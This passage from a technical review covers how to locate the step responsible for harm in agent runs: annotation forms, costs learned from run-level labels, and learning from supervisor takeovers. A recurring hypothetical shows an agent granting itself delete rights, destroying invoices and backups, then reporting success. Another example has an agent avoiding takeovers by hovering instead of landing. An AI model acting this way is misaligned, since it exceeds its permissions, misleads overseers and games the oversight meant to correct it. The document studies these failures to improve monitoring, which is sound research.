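An interval also doesn't settle which event to mark. In *FailPoint-X*, the annotator chooses the main event, which need not be the first. Allowing Claude's origins to differ by one step from the experts' decisive steps in Who&When raises the match only from 45% to 59%. Most of the remaining differences are too large for a narrow interval to cover, but an interval covering steps 2 to 6 of the invoice run would include the harmless compression of old logs.

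If several steps are reasonable answers, annotators can list them all. In TRAIL, a data set where people marked every error they found, Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one error in 81% of 143 runs, with an average of four. Accepting only one of them would penalise other correct answers. But some ways of scoring a list can reward an annotator for naming everything. Xu and Gao found this in Aegis, a data set where the task is to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. Blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. Neither study tested whether people agree more readily on a set than on a single step.

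**Separate fields for the mistake and its discovery.** An annotator with space for only one step may mark where the problem became obvious rather than where it began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses separate fields for where the fault began, where it became visible, whether anyone flagged it and what they did about it. The fault and the visible failure were a median of 5.5 steps apart in the Who&When runs. Somebody or something flagged a problem in 29 of the study's 95 failed runs, but no response fully corrected it. Detailed forms need a trial. A pilot with 20 runs revealed 14 places where the available answers did not fit what had happened. There are no figures for how well people agree when they use these fields.

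Showing annotators the run one step at a time should reduce hindsight bias, because they judge each step before seeing what it led to. Zhang and colleagues tested this only on models. The table gives GPT-4o's results when it was not given the correct answer to the task.

| | Whole run at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Right step, shorter runs | 13.5% | 15.3% |
| Right step, longer runs | 3.5% | 8.8% |
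| Right agent, shorter runs | 51.1% | 26.0% |
| Right agent, longer runs | 53.4% | 32.8% |

When GPT-4o stopped reading at the first step it considered a mistake, it named the step a little more accurately but the agent much less accurately. It could not see whether the agents later recovered. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain on steps to models' difficulty with long texts, which is unrelated to hindsight, so the experiment provides little evidence about people. The human annotator in Shen and colleagues' study did not know how the runs had ended, but nobody labelled the same runs with the endings visible.

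Hiding the ending from annotators also works better for labelling the boundary than for labelling the origin or the last preventable step, because those two can depend on facts that emerge only later.

If annotators mark the labels they doubt, others can review those labels first, as the Who&When experts did. Tang and colleagues sent uncertain cases to a third person. Neither study tested whether the doubtful labels were wrong more often. The scale also has to separate doubtful labels from confident ones. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Claude rated its confidence as high for 38 records, medium for 55 and low for only 2. Keeping the original doubt in the data after a discussion also makes sense, because otherwise a label that three people settled on after an hour of argument looks the same as an obvious one.

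### A form for the missing invoices

The form below combines several of these ideas. Its instructions list the company's rules and define the harm as the permanent loss of the invoices. The annotator answers the first question while reading one step at a time. They answer the others after seeing the ending and learning how old the note was and what the backup store contained. For each moment, they can give a step, a range of steps or "none", and they say whether they are sure.

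| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which step first breaks one of the listed rules? | Step 5, sure |
| What is the earliest mistake from which the harm developed? | Step 2, unsure |
| What is the latest step at which stopping the agent, before it acts, would still have prevented the harm? | Step 6, sure |
| Why was the earliest mistake wrong, and how did it lead to the harm? | The agent relied on an old note without checking the files, so it deleted invoices that the company still needed. |

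The first three answers are the boundary, the origin and the last preventable step. The reason an annotator gives helps when annotators disagree. Suppose one chooses step 2 because the agent trusted the note, and another chooses step 5 because the agent deleted files based on the note. They agree about what happened and differ only over what counts as the earliest mistake. But if the second annotator thinks the note was accurate when the agent read it, they disagree about a fact that someone can check.

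For the expired certificate, the annotator would answer "none" to the first and third questions, assuming no listed rule covers renewals. For the second, they would give the range of steps during which the agent should have started the renewal, and they would write what the agent failed to do as the reason.

Nobody has tested this form. A fair test would give it to one pair of annotators and ask another pair only "which step was unsafe?" Both pairs would label the same runs, including some with omissions and several mistakes. Comparing kappa for each question would show whether the extra questions improve agreement enough to justify the time they take.

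## Learning a constraint from one label on a whole run

Many annotators only accept or reject a run, without naming a step. A learning method can then find the step to blame only by comparing runs. A step that appears often in rejected runs and rarely in accepted ones is probably related to the rejections.

### Giving every step the label of its run

In Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), a method from Chirra and colleagues, the agent produces runs and an evaluator labels some of them. A classifier learns from the labels which states and actions are unsafe, the agent trains with the classifier's output as its cost, and the cycle repeats. A segment of a run counts as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe, and a segment can be the entire run.

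An obvious way to fit such labels is to give every step a probability of being safe and multiply these probabilities to get the probability for the run. In a run of 1,000 steps, however, the product is about 0.00004 even if every step has a 99% chance of being safe. When Chirra and colleagues trained a classifier this way, the gradients that guide its learning quickly vanished or exploded. They therefore copy the run's label onto every step and train an ordinary classifier on the separate steps. Many of the copied labels are wrong, because most steps in an unsafe run may be harmless. But harmless steps also occur in safe runs, where they get the right label, and the classifier averages over both. With enough data, its score for a step approaches

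$$\text{score}=\frac{n_{\text{unsafe}}}{n_{\text{unsafe}}+n_{\text{safe}}},$$

where the two counts are how often the step occurs in unsafe and in safe segments. RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if the score is above one half and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the invoice agent has produced 100 runs, of which the evaluator labelled 30 unsafe and 70 safe.

| Step | Unsafe runs with it | Safe runs with it | Score | Cost |
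|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a folder without asking | 28 | 2 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Compresses old logs | 30 | 70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Compresses old logs, if it did so in fewer safe runs | 30 | 20 | 0.60 | 1 |

In the two safe runs with a deletion, the evaluator may have accepted the deletion because the folder was empty. The last row shows how the method can go wrong. If the agent compressed logs only when the disk was nearly full, and a nearly full disk also led it to delete folders, log compression would appear mostly in unsafe runs and get the same cost as the deletion.

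Chirra and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case where the labels are correct and the feedback covers every state, the method's only mistake is to assign a cost to some safe states. Every unsafe state gets a cost, but so does any safe state that occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. An agent that stays within its budget on the learned cost therefore also stays within it on the true cost, though it may be more cautious than necessary. The error is certain to disappear only when each segment is a single step. Raising the budget a little improved results on one task where the learned cost was too high, but nobody can tell in advance how large an increase is safe.

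The method also needs enough safe runs. In a driving simulator, the untrained agent drove so badly that an evaluator would have labelled every long segment unsafe, and every step would have scored close to 1. Chirra and colleagues therefore used labels on single states there and in four tasks where the agent touches small obstacles only briefly. In the other seven tasks, they used one label per run of 500 or 1,000 steps and needed about 650 to 4,200 labelled runs per task. A script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels.

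The method worked well on these seven tasks. In one, a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, must stay under a speed limit. After training, it broke the limit on 0.06% of steps and earned an average reward of 2,113, compared with 2,787 for the best run of an algorithm given the true cost. A cost function learned from one robot could also train a robot with a different body to circle inside a boundary. The second robot crossed the boundary less often than one trained on the true cost, though it earned less reward. The cost function had therefore captured something about the task's limits, not just the first robot's behaviour.

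### A factor for every step

RLSF needs to know the budget. TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, needs neither the cost nor the budget. It learns from verdicts on prefixes or whole runs. Since it treats violations as irreversible, the probability that a run is still free of one can only fall or stay the same as the run goes on. Let $P_t$ be the predicted probability that no violation has happened by step *t*, with $P_0=1$. Each step then has a factor between 0 and 1, and the prediction for the whole run is the product of the factors:

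$$f_t=\frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}},\qquad P_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T} f_t .$$

A factor of 1 means the step adds no evidence of a violation, and a factor of 0.3 means it cuts the remaining probability that no violation has occurred by 70%. The factors come from a neural network that processes the run in order and keeps a summary of the steps so far, so the same action can get different factors in different runs. Deleting a folder might get a factor near 1 if someone has confirmed the deletion and a low factor otherwise.

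Training adjusts the network to make the following loss small, where *y* is 1 for an acceptable run and 0 for a violating one:

$$\text{loss}=-y\log P_T-(1-y)\log(1-P_T).$$

The loss for a rejected run depends only on the product of its steps' factors, so if a network gives the run a probability of 0.13, the loss is the same whether the whole drop is at step 2, at step 5 or spread over all seven steps. Accepted runs help determine where the drop goes, because training on them pushes all their factors towards 1. Steps that are common in accepted runs therefore keep factors near 1, and the drop that rejected runs require ends up on the steps that distinguish them from accepted runs.

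TraCeS thus keeps the product of probabilities that Chirra and colleagues gave up. To keep training stable, Low and colleagues add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, and don't let any probability fall below about 0.001.

The negative logarithm turns each factor into a cost, $c_t=-\log f_t$, so that costs add up where factors multiply. With invented factors for the missing-invoices run, this gives:

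| Step | Factor | Probability of no violation so far | Cost | Share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the folders | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2. Trusts the outdated note | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 3. Gives itself delete rights | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 5% |
| 4. Compresses old logs | 1 | 0.86 | 0 | 0% |
| 5. Deletes the folder | 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.20 | 59% |
| 6. Empties the backup store | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 34% |
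| 7. Reports success | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0% |

The total cost is 2.05. To turn such totals into a constraint, somebody chooses the share *d* of runs that must be acceptable. Low and colleagues use 90%. The average of $P_T$ over the agent's runs should then be at least *d*. Standard algorithms need a sum of costs rather than a product of factors, so they take logarithms. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so it is enough to require

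$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le -\log d .$$

For *d* = 0.9, the average cost per run can be at most 0.105. The invoice run's cost is almost twenty times that limit, and the cost of step 3 alone is enough to reach it.

The cost constraint is stricter than the original requirement. If all of the agent's other runs had zero cost, requiring an average probability of at least 0.9 would let about 11% of its runs look like the invoice run, while the cost constraint would allow only about 5%.

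### What the experiments showed

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated robot tasks with a hidden budget of 25. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that was given the true cost and the budget; RLSF, which was given the budget; and a simple network that had to estimate both the cost and the budget. In the results below, a method counts as within budget if the average cost of its trained agents was at most 25.

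| Method | Knows | Tasks within budget | Labelled runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Cost and budget | 7 of 12 | None needed |
| RLSF | Budget | 7 of 8 | 3,244 to 15,227 |
| Simple network | Neither | 5 of 12 | 6,000 or 12,000 |
| TraCeS | Neither | 12 of 12 | 2,627 to 8,832 |

RLSF's software supported eight of the twelve tasks, and TraCeS used fewer labelled runs than RLSF on six of those. With only 1,000 labelled runs per task, TraCeS still stayed within budget on all twelve tasks, and the simple network did so on two. These label counts exclude the labelled data that Low and colleagues used to prepare the estimator before the agent started learning. Safety also meant giving up some reward. On HalfCheetah, TraCeS earned 2,373, compared with 3,008 for PPO-Lagrangian.

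For these results, the estimator received a verdict on the run so far every 20 steps, or every 5 in the shorter tasks, so a labelled run of 1,000 steps came with 50 verdicts rather than one. Low and colleagues tested a single verdict, given at the end of the run, on four tasks.

| Task | Average cost with regular verdicts, 1,000 labelled runs | Average cost with one verdict at the end, 5,000 labelled runs |
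|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 | 50.8 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 6.2 |

Even with five times as many labelled runs, two of the four tasks went over budget. HalfCheetah's results varied very widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 51.6 across repetitions. One verdict per run can be enough, but it is much less reliable than verdicts at regular checkpoints. Low and colleagues explain that fewer checkpoints give the estimator fewer before-and-after comparisons within the same run, which makes it harder to distinguish a step that merely accompanies violations from one that indicates them.

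They also flipped some of the verdicts at random, again on four tasks. With 10% of the verdicts wrong, three tasks stayed within budget and the fourth, Hopper, rose to 27.3. With 20% wrong, only one stayed within budget and Hopper reached 49.0. *SafeMIL* (2025) deals with unreliable labels by learning a cost under which a group of bad runs scores higher on average than a group of unlabelled ones, which can still hold if some members are mislabelled. But random errors are easier to average out than outcome bias, which pushes an annotator's labels in the same direction every time.

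In a small study with human labels, an annotator watched the HalfCheetah robot and rejected every run in which it fell over within 150 steps. Each method learned from 100 labelled runs, in three repetitions. The annotator then judged 30 new runs per method without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed upright in 20 of the 30 with TraCeS, 15 with RLSF and 10 with the simple network. Thirty runs per method are too few to rank the methods with any confidence. A fall is also easy to see and to place in time, so the study provides little evidence about harms with a hidden origin.

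### The violation and its cause

Because the tasks were simulated, Low and colleagues could compare the learned costs with the true ones. The learned cost was low at steps where the true cost was zero, and it typically peaked around the step where the accumulated true cost crossed 25, even though the estimator never had access to the true cost or the budget.

A peak still doesn't show that the step where it occurs caused the violation. In the earlier example, where the total cost first exceeds the budget at step 35, a perfect estimator would assign the whole violation to step 35 and none of it to earlier steps, even though each of the 25 steps before step 35 had the same cost.

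The verdicts at the checkpoints determine which steps get the blame. If a prefix is acceptable, all of its factors must be near 1. If the next checkpoint is in violation, the drop must come somewhere between the end of that prefix and the checkpoint. After the violation there is nothing left to predict, so later steps get factors near 1 whatever the agent does. In the invoice run, suppose the annotator counts an unconfirmed deletion as a violation and gives a verdict after every step. A perfect estimator would then put all the blame on step 5, even though step 6 makes the loss permanent. If only permanent loss counts, the blame moves to step 6. Step 2 gets no blame in either case, because a prefix that ends there contains no violation.

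When verdicts are accurate and frequent, the method therefore finds the boundary as the annotator understands it, not the origin. If the only verdict comes at the end of the run, no verdict fixes the intermediate predictions, so the estimator can put the drop wherever rejected runs start to look different from accepted ones.

Low and colleagues call the learned credits "control-relevant safety surrogates" and say that these do not recover the true cost. The verdicts alone cannot identify the true cost, because different costs can produce the same verdicts. For example, if every cost and the budget were doubled, exactly the same runs would be acceptable. Low and colleagues suspect that a similar ambiguity made the simple network erratic, since it had to estimate the cost and the budget together.

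### Return decomposition

An older technique, *return decomposition*, handles delayed rewards in a similar way but can assign blame to an earlier step. In the best-known version, *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a network predicts the run's total reward at every step. The change in the prediction at each step becomes that step's reward. In a bowling video game where the score arrived only at the end, this method rewarded the actions that had steered the ball.

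*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to safety. An unsafe run has a total cost of 1, and the network spreads it over the steps according to how much each one raises the predicted chance of a violation. Suppose the network's predictions for the invoice run matched the earlier restart values, which put the chance of permanent loss at 10% at the start and 50% after step 2. Step 1 would then receive 0.10, because the prediction counts as 0 before the run begins. Step 2 would receive 0.40, step 3 would receive 0.10, and steps 5 and 6 would receive 0.20 each. The outdated note at step 2 would receive the largest share because this network predicts how the run will end, whereas TraCeS estimates whether a violation has already happened.

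A forecast can still miss an early cause. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe an "explaining away" problem, in which a network predicts the outcome from later states and never learns which earlier actions led to them. An empty folder and an empty backup store are enough to predict that the invoices are lost, so the network can make that prediction without learning anything about the note. To address this, they give the network mainly the changes from one step to the next.

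Gelo and colleagues tested their version on simulated highway driving and a robot arm, ending each run at the first unsafe step. They report roughly five times fewer violations. They also prove that any way of spreading the cost leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the total for each run stays the same. This holds even if the network's predictions are poor, because a correction at the last step restores the total. Spreading the cost helps because the agent learns more easily from many small costs than from a single one at the end.

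This proof is a problem for anyone who wants to use the learned costs to assign blame. If many ways of assigning the cost to steps lead to the same best policy, an agent's good behaviour is no evidence that the learned costs fall on the right steps. Gelo and colleagues themselves say the method finds "statistical, not causal, associations". Some simpler variants don't try to assign the cost to particular steps. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes an existing method that gives every step an equal share of the total.

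### How many labels it takes

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, proved that an agent can learn from one binary label per run if the labels follow a statistical model of a known form. The number of runs this takes can be enormous, however. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide a run of *H* steps into *m* equal segments, each of which gets a thumbs up or down. The higher the segment's total reward, the likelier a thumbs up. They prove that the reward an agent loses while learning can grow with a factor of about

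$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\Big),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward a step can have. If $H r_{\max}$ is 20, the factor is about 22,000 with one label per run and about 12 with four. A long segment can have such an extreme total that it nearly always gets the same label, whatever the agent does at any one step. The driving simulator in which every long segment would have been unsafe is a practical example. If the evaluator reports the segment's total instead of a thumbs up or down, extra segments hardly help.

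Steps far from the end of a run can also be harder to judge from its outcome. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies processes in which every later step blurs the trace that an earlier one leaves in the outcome. In an example with 50 manufacturing stages and 10,000 tested products, the final test can be used to judge only about the last 47 stages. Beyond that, the number of products needed grows exponentially with distance. If all stages blur the trace equally, evenly spaced checkpoints are the best remedy. How far this applies to an agent's behaviour depends on the harm. The trace of a deleted folder need not fade at all, because the folder stays deleted, but a false belief that the agent might have corrected along the way leaves a much weaker trace.

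Other results are more encouraging. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows that totals for whole runs can replace rewards for single steps, with added difficulty that grows only polynomially with the length of the run, provided that the data cover the relevant states and actions well. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that, for learning from a fixed data set, the added difficulty is one extra factor of the run's length. These results don't extend to Emadi's processes, because coverage gets exponentially worse as those processes get longer. All of the results, including Emadi's, are about learning to act well, which an agent can do without anyone knowing which step was to blame.

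### What more labels cannot settle

Labelling more runs cannot always settle which step is to blame. Suppose the invoice agent gives itself delete rights in exactly the runs where it later deletes a folder without asking. RLSF then gives the two steps the same score. TraCeS, with one verdict at the end of each run, fits the labels equally well whether the two steps have factors of 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.3 and 0.9. The same problem arises if the annotator gives each run a number. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) estimates the value of each step from the totals of whole runs, which amounts to solving one equation per run. If the two steps together always add 1 to the total, every such run gives the same equation, $c_3+c_5=1$, and more of these runs won't determine how to divide the 1 between the steps.

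A label on the prefix that ends between the two steps would show where the violation happened, but not whether taking the delete rights contributed to it. Finding that out requires runs in which the agent takes one step without the other, such as a run restarted from step 3 with the rights withheld.

A cause can also look the same in safe runs as in unsafe ones. Suppose the agent reads and trusts a note in all 100 runs, and the note is wrong in only 30 of them. If the record doesn't show how old the note is, trusting it looks the same every time and gets a score of 0.30, the same as compressing logs. Low and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, where a step that is common in accepted runs tends to get a factor near 1 even when it occurs in a violating run. The method would then assign the blame to a later step that does look different, most likely the deletion. Recording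 the note's date would solve this problem, but collecting more verdicts would not.

RLSF can also blame a step that comes after the harm. Suppose the agent writes "archive removed" in its final report whenever it has deleted the folder. The sentence appears in the same 28 unsafe and 2 safe runs as the deletion, so RLSF gives it a score of 0.93. A verdict just before the report would clear the sentence by showing that the run was already in violation. Even one label tied to a moment, such as when a person takes over from the agent, can therefore rule out steps that no number of whole-run verdicts could.

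## Takeovers as labels, and the delay before them

Robots and self-driving cars often learn while a *supervisor*, a person with a second set of controls, watches them. When the supervisor gets worried, they take control, correct the problem and hand control back. The robot's software records when each takeover happens, so nobody has to review the run afterwards to label it.

Some methods use only what the supervisor does during the takeover. HG-DAgger, a widely used example, adds the supervisor's actions to the training data and trains the agent to copy them. This shows the agent how to get out of trouble but not how to avoid it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment. *RLIF* adds that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting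 it well, so the timing of a takeover can be useful even when the correction is poor. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also learns from the steps where nobody intervenes, since a supervisor who leaves the agent alone presumably thinks it is doing well.

### The steps just before a takeover

A method that uses the timing of a takeover needs a rule for which steps to label as bad. Such methods usually assume that the agent was doing badly just before the takeover. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes an early example, expert intervention learning, from 2020. In its description, states without a takeover count as good. The bad states begin shortly before the takeover, to allow for the supervisor's reaction time, and end shortly before the supervisor hands back control, because the recovery also passes through undesirable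 states. Methods of this kind work well only if the supervisor intervenes consistently.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes a milder rule, used in Sirius, a system for training robot arms. The operator took about two seconds to react, and the robot made roughly 15 actions in that time. Sirius therefore gives the 15 actions before each takeover a weight of zero, so the robot does not learn to copy them. If some of those actions were good, the robot loses a little training data, but it doesn't learn to avoid them. When Liu and colleagues treated these actions like any others, the robot did worse. Each task had only one operator, whose reactions and tolerance of risk may have influenced the results.

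RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) gives the step just before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step 0, so the agent learns to avoid takeovers. Reinforcement learning estimates the value of a step from what usually follows it, so a step that regularly leads to a takeover ten steps later will get a low value too.

This only works if supervisors are more likely to intervene when the agent is acting badly. Luo and colleagues tested how much that matters using simulated supervisors. Some usually took over when their own action looked clearly better than the agent's, and others took over at random moments. With the well-timed takeovers, a simulated hand learning to turn a pen averaged 78 and a walking robot averaged 104, on a scale where 100 is a strong expert's score. With the random takeovers, they averaged 35 and 67. The timing carried a lot of information, but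 these simulated supervisors reacted without delay.

### A delay of a second and a half

Suppose a kitchen robot takes ten steps a second. At step 100 it grips a full glass by the rim, which is a mistake. All its other steps would be fine if it had gripped the glass better.

| Time after the mistake | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 s | 85–99 | The robot reaches for the glass |
| 0 s | 100 | It grips the glass by the rim |
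| 0.1–1.4 s | 101–114 | It carries the glass towards the table |
| 1.5 s | 115 | The supervisor takes over |

The takeover comes 15 steps after the cause. Which steps get the blame depends on how far back the method looks:

| Steps labelled bad | Includes the bad grip? | Sound steps labelled bad |
|---|---|---|
| The last step (114) | No | 1 |
| The last 5 (110–114) | No | 5 |
| The last 15 (100–114) | Yes | 14 |
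| The last 30 (85–114) | Yes | 29 |

A window that is too short misses the cause, but lengthening it labels more sound steps as unsafe. The 15-step window includes the cause of this takeover, but if the supervisor needs two seconds to take over next time, the cause will be 20 steps back, outside the window. With enough data, a learning method may still identify the sound steps by averaging over many runs, as with labels on whole runs.

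The delay can matter just as much for software agents. Suppose the invoice agent takes a step every two seconds, and its supervisor needs five seconds to read a command, understand it and press stop. The supervisor sees the deletion at step 5, but by the time they press stop, the agent has emptied the backup store and reported success. RLIF would then penalise the report.

### Learning from late takeovers

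Reaction time is only one reason supervisors take over late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that supervisors sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the agent would recover. The researchers also expect supervisors to wait longer as the agent improves and they come to trust it.

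They model the supervisor as keeping a private count of how badly the agent has done over the last *w* steps, and taking over when

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i)>\alpha .$$

Here $c^*$ is the cost the supervisor would assign to each step and $\alpha$ is the total they will tolerate. An attentive supervisor has a low $\alpha$ and a distracted one a high $\alpha$. The learning method doesn't know $c^*$, so it asks the supervisor to rate each takeover on a four-point scale:

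1. The agent made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. It made a serious mistake that would cause a crash within ten steps, slowed down a lot, or missed a clear chance to complete the task.
3. The run was about to end unless somebody intervened immediately.
4. The agent had already crashed, or the supervisor could no longer save it.

These ratings allow comparisons between stretches of different runs. A stretch that ended in a takeover at level 2 should have a higher total cost than any stretch without a takeover where the supervisor's threshold was 2 or lower. The method fits a cost for each step to many such comparisons, so no one has to decide in advance which step before a takeover was to blame. The agent then learns to avoid high-cost actions while still copying the supervisor's corrections.

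Zhu and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with human supervisors. The table gives the share of test runs that ended early because the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs learned from rated takeovers | 34% | 24% | 40% |
| Copying the corrections (HG-DAgger) | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Expert intervention learning | 100% | 30% | 44% |

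The gain was large on the highway, where the method had more than 2,200 takeovers to learn from, and small at the intersection. Expert intervention learning was tested with windows of 5 and 30 steps. Labelling everything in the 30-step window as bad worked poorly, which suggests that averaging still left too many sound steps treated as bad.

In addition to using the comparisons, Zhu and colleagues added random noise to the supervisors' actions and trained the cost function to give noisier actions a higher cost. Without this extra training, 99% of highway runs ended early. Early endings rose from 34% to 58% when the method used the threshold that the supervisors had been aiming for instead of the one they reported in their ratings afterwards. The ratings describe how bad things had become, and a sudden emergency can get a 3 even if the supervisor reacts at once, so nobody can convert a rating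 into a number of steps to look back.

To measure the effect of delay directly, they trained a simulated humanoid robot on equally large sets of takeovers by a simulated supervisor. The robot scored 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones, about a fifth less than with short delays. Because this experiment used HG-DAgger, which only copies corrections, it shows that late corrections teach less but doesn't measure the harm from blaming the wrong steps.

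### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) tested how delay affects RLIF, comparing it with their own method, RIFT (residual intervention fine-tuning). When a spacecraft learning to land made a bad enough move, a simulated supervisor stopped it a fixed number of steps later.

| Delay in steps | Successful landings, RLIF | Successful landings, RIFT |
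|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

The RLIF figures for delays of up to 20 steps are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, but the collapse at 32 steps is clear. Pronovost and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of credit assignment. Discounting cannot explain much of it, because with their discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 32 steps away still counts for 72% of its full size. A more likely reason is that the supervisor stops the run after the delay even if the spacecraft has corrected its mistake, so good recoveries get the same penalty as failures to recover.

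RIFT starts from a policy $\pi_0$ that has learned from demonstrations, and looks for a new policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big].$$

The first term penalises the probability $\phi$ of a takeover. The second, with weight $\omega$, penalises the new policy for differing from the starting one. The discount factor is $\gamma$. Takeovers can leave out much of what the agent needs to learn about the task, and the starting policy supplies what is missing. In one experiment, the supervisor intervened only if the spacecraft descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid takeovers by staying in the air, while RIFT learned to land.

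A good starting policy can make up for badly placed penalties, so RIFT's resistance to delay doesn't show that it identifies the step to blame. When Pronovost and colleagues started RIFT from a policy that had learned only from takeovers and landed successfully nearly half the time, further training barely improved it. All their supervisors were simulated, so they could control the delay exactly but could not test what makes a person intervene.

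### What people react to

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Q-OIL*. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, including picking up an object and putting it in a bin, which produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. To judge the robot's actions, the researchers trained a separate, much better policy for each task and used it to estimate how promising each state was.

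If people react to single bad actions, the robot's action at the moment of a takeover should be worse than usual. It wasn't: compared with the best available action, it was about as good as at other times. What distinguished takeovers was the robot's recent progress,

$$V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k}),$$

the change in the estimated value of its situation over the last *k* steps. People tended to take over after this value had stopped rising or had begun to fall. On data held back for testing, a model based on recent progress predicted 61% of takeovers, and one based on the latest action predicted 45%. Both raised many false alarms. Only 18% of the takeovers predicted by the progress model actually happened, compared with 11% for the other, so most of what makes a person intervene at a particular moment remains unexplained.

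When a takeover follows a stall, there may be no single step to blame. The robot may have gone wrong much earlier, or made many small moves that achieved nothing. Penalising the last step then punishes whatever the robot was doing when the supervisor lost patience. It also puts the blame on the most recent event, as people often do.

These results may not carry over to dangerous work. Nothing on the robot's table could hurt anyone, and the participants stepped in when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. Someone supervising a car would probably react faster to a single bad turn of the wheel.

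### Shaping the label over a failed run

In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) wanted a monitor for a robot that makes sandwiches in six stages, from bottom bun to top bun. The robot's software already recorded whether a human was in control, but they say this record can't serve as the label because the operator reacts some time after the mistake, and the actions during a takeover are the operator's, not the robot's.

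They therefore start the "mistake" label 1.5 seconds before each takeover and end it 3 seconds after the takeover begins. They leave the period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover out of this part of the training, because the mistake may or may not have begun by then. In the glass example, their rule would label steps 100 to 114 as bad and ignore steps 65 to 99. This avoids guessing about the uncertain steps, but the rule still uses the same 1.5-second delay for every takeover.

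Adding these labels to a smaller set of hand-marked mistakes raised the monitor's average precision, a measure of how well its alarms match the labels, from 0.38 to 0.82 on 24 test runs. The monitor raised the alarm before the operator took over in 95% of cases, up from 35%, typically 2.4 seconds ahead. But the test labels also came from takeovers, so the precision score measures agreement with the operator rather than with an independent judgement of what went wrong. The monitor's predictions also still came several seconds after the true failure.

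The monitor also estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1, so every frame of a run needs a label. In a successful run of *N* frames, frame *k* gets the label $0.99^{N-1-k}$. At two frames a second, the label rises from about 0.23 to 1 over a typical run of 73 seconds. For a failed run, an annotator marks only the stage at which it went wrong, and a formula generates the labels from that. Sa and colleagues compared five such formulas.

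| Shape | Label before the failure | Label after it | Prediction error | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, then decay | Same as in a successful run | Falls by 1% per frame | 0.00051 | 0.143 |
| Scaled by outcome | The successful label times the share of stages completed | 0 | 0.00192 | 0.309 |
| Cliff | Same as in a successful run | 0 | 0.00202 | 0.254 |
| Straight line | Moves steadily from the usual starting value to the share of stages completed | 0 | 0.00190 | 0.249 |
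| Late change | As in a successful run at first, then moves to the share of stages completed | 0 | 0.00178 | 0.250 |

The "scaled by outcome" shape assigns some of the blame too early. If the robot fails at the fifth of six stages, the first frame is labelled 0.15 instead of 0.23. Nothing has gone wrong by then, and the video looks the same as in a successful run, so no monitor could learn the difference from the video. The cliff avoids this but requires the estimate to drop to zero between two nearly identical frames. In the shape that Sa and colleagues prefer, the label falls gradually and still reflects how far the robot got.

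Sa and colleagues' preferred shape had by far the lowest prediction error, though they measured each shape's error against its own labels. It is therefore the easiest shape to learn, but not necessarily the most accurate. It also had the smallest gap between the average predictions for successful and failed runs. They argue that this is because the other shapes drop straight to zero, which makes a failure at the fifth stage look like one at the first. They didn't test the simplest label, zero for every frame of a failed run, which they reject because it teaches the monitor that good early work predicts failure. For all five shapes, they also assume that every stage takes equally long, so the marked moment of failure can be wrong by several seconds.

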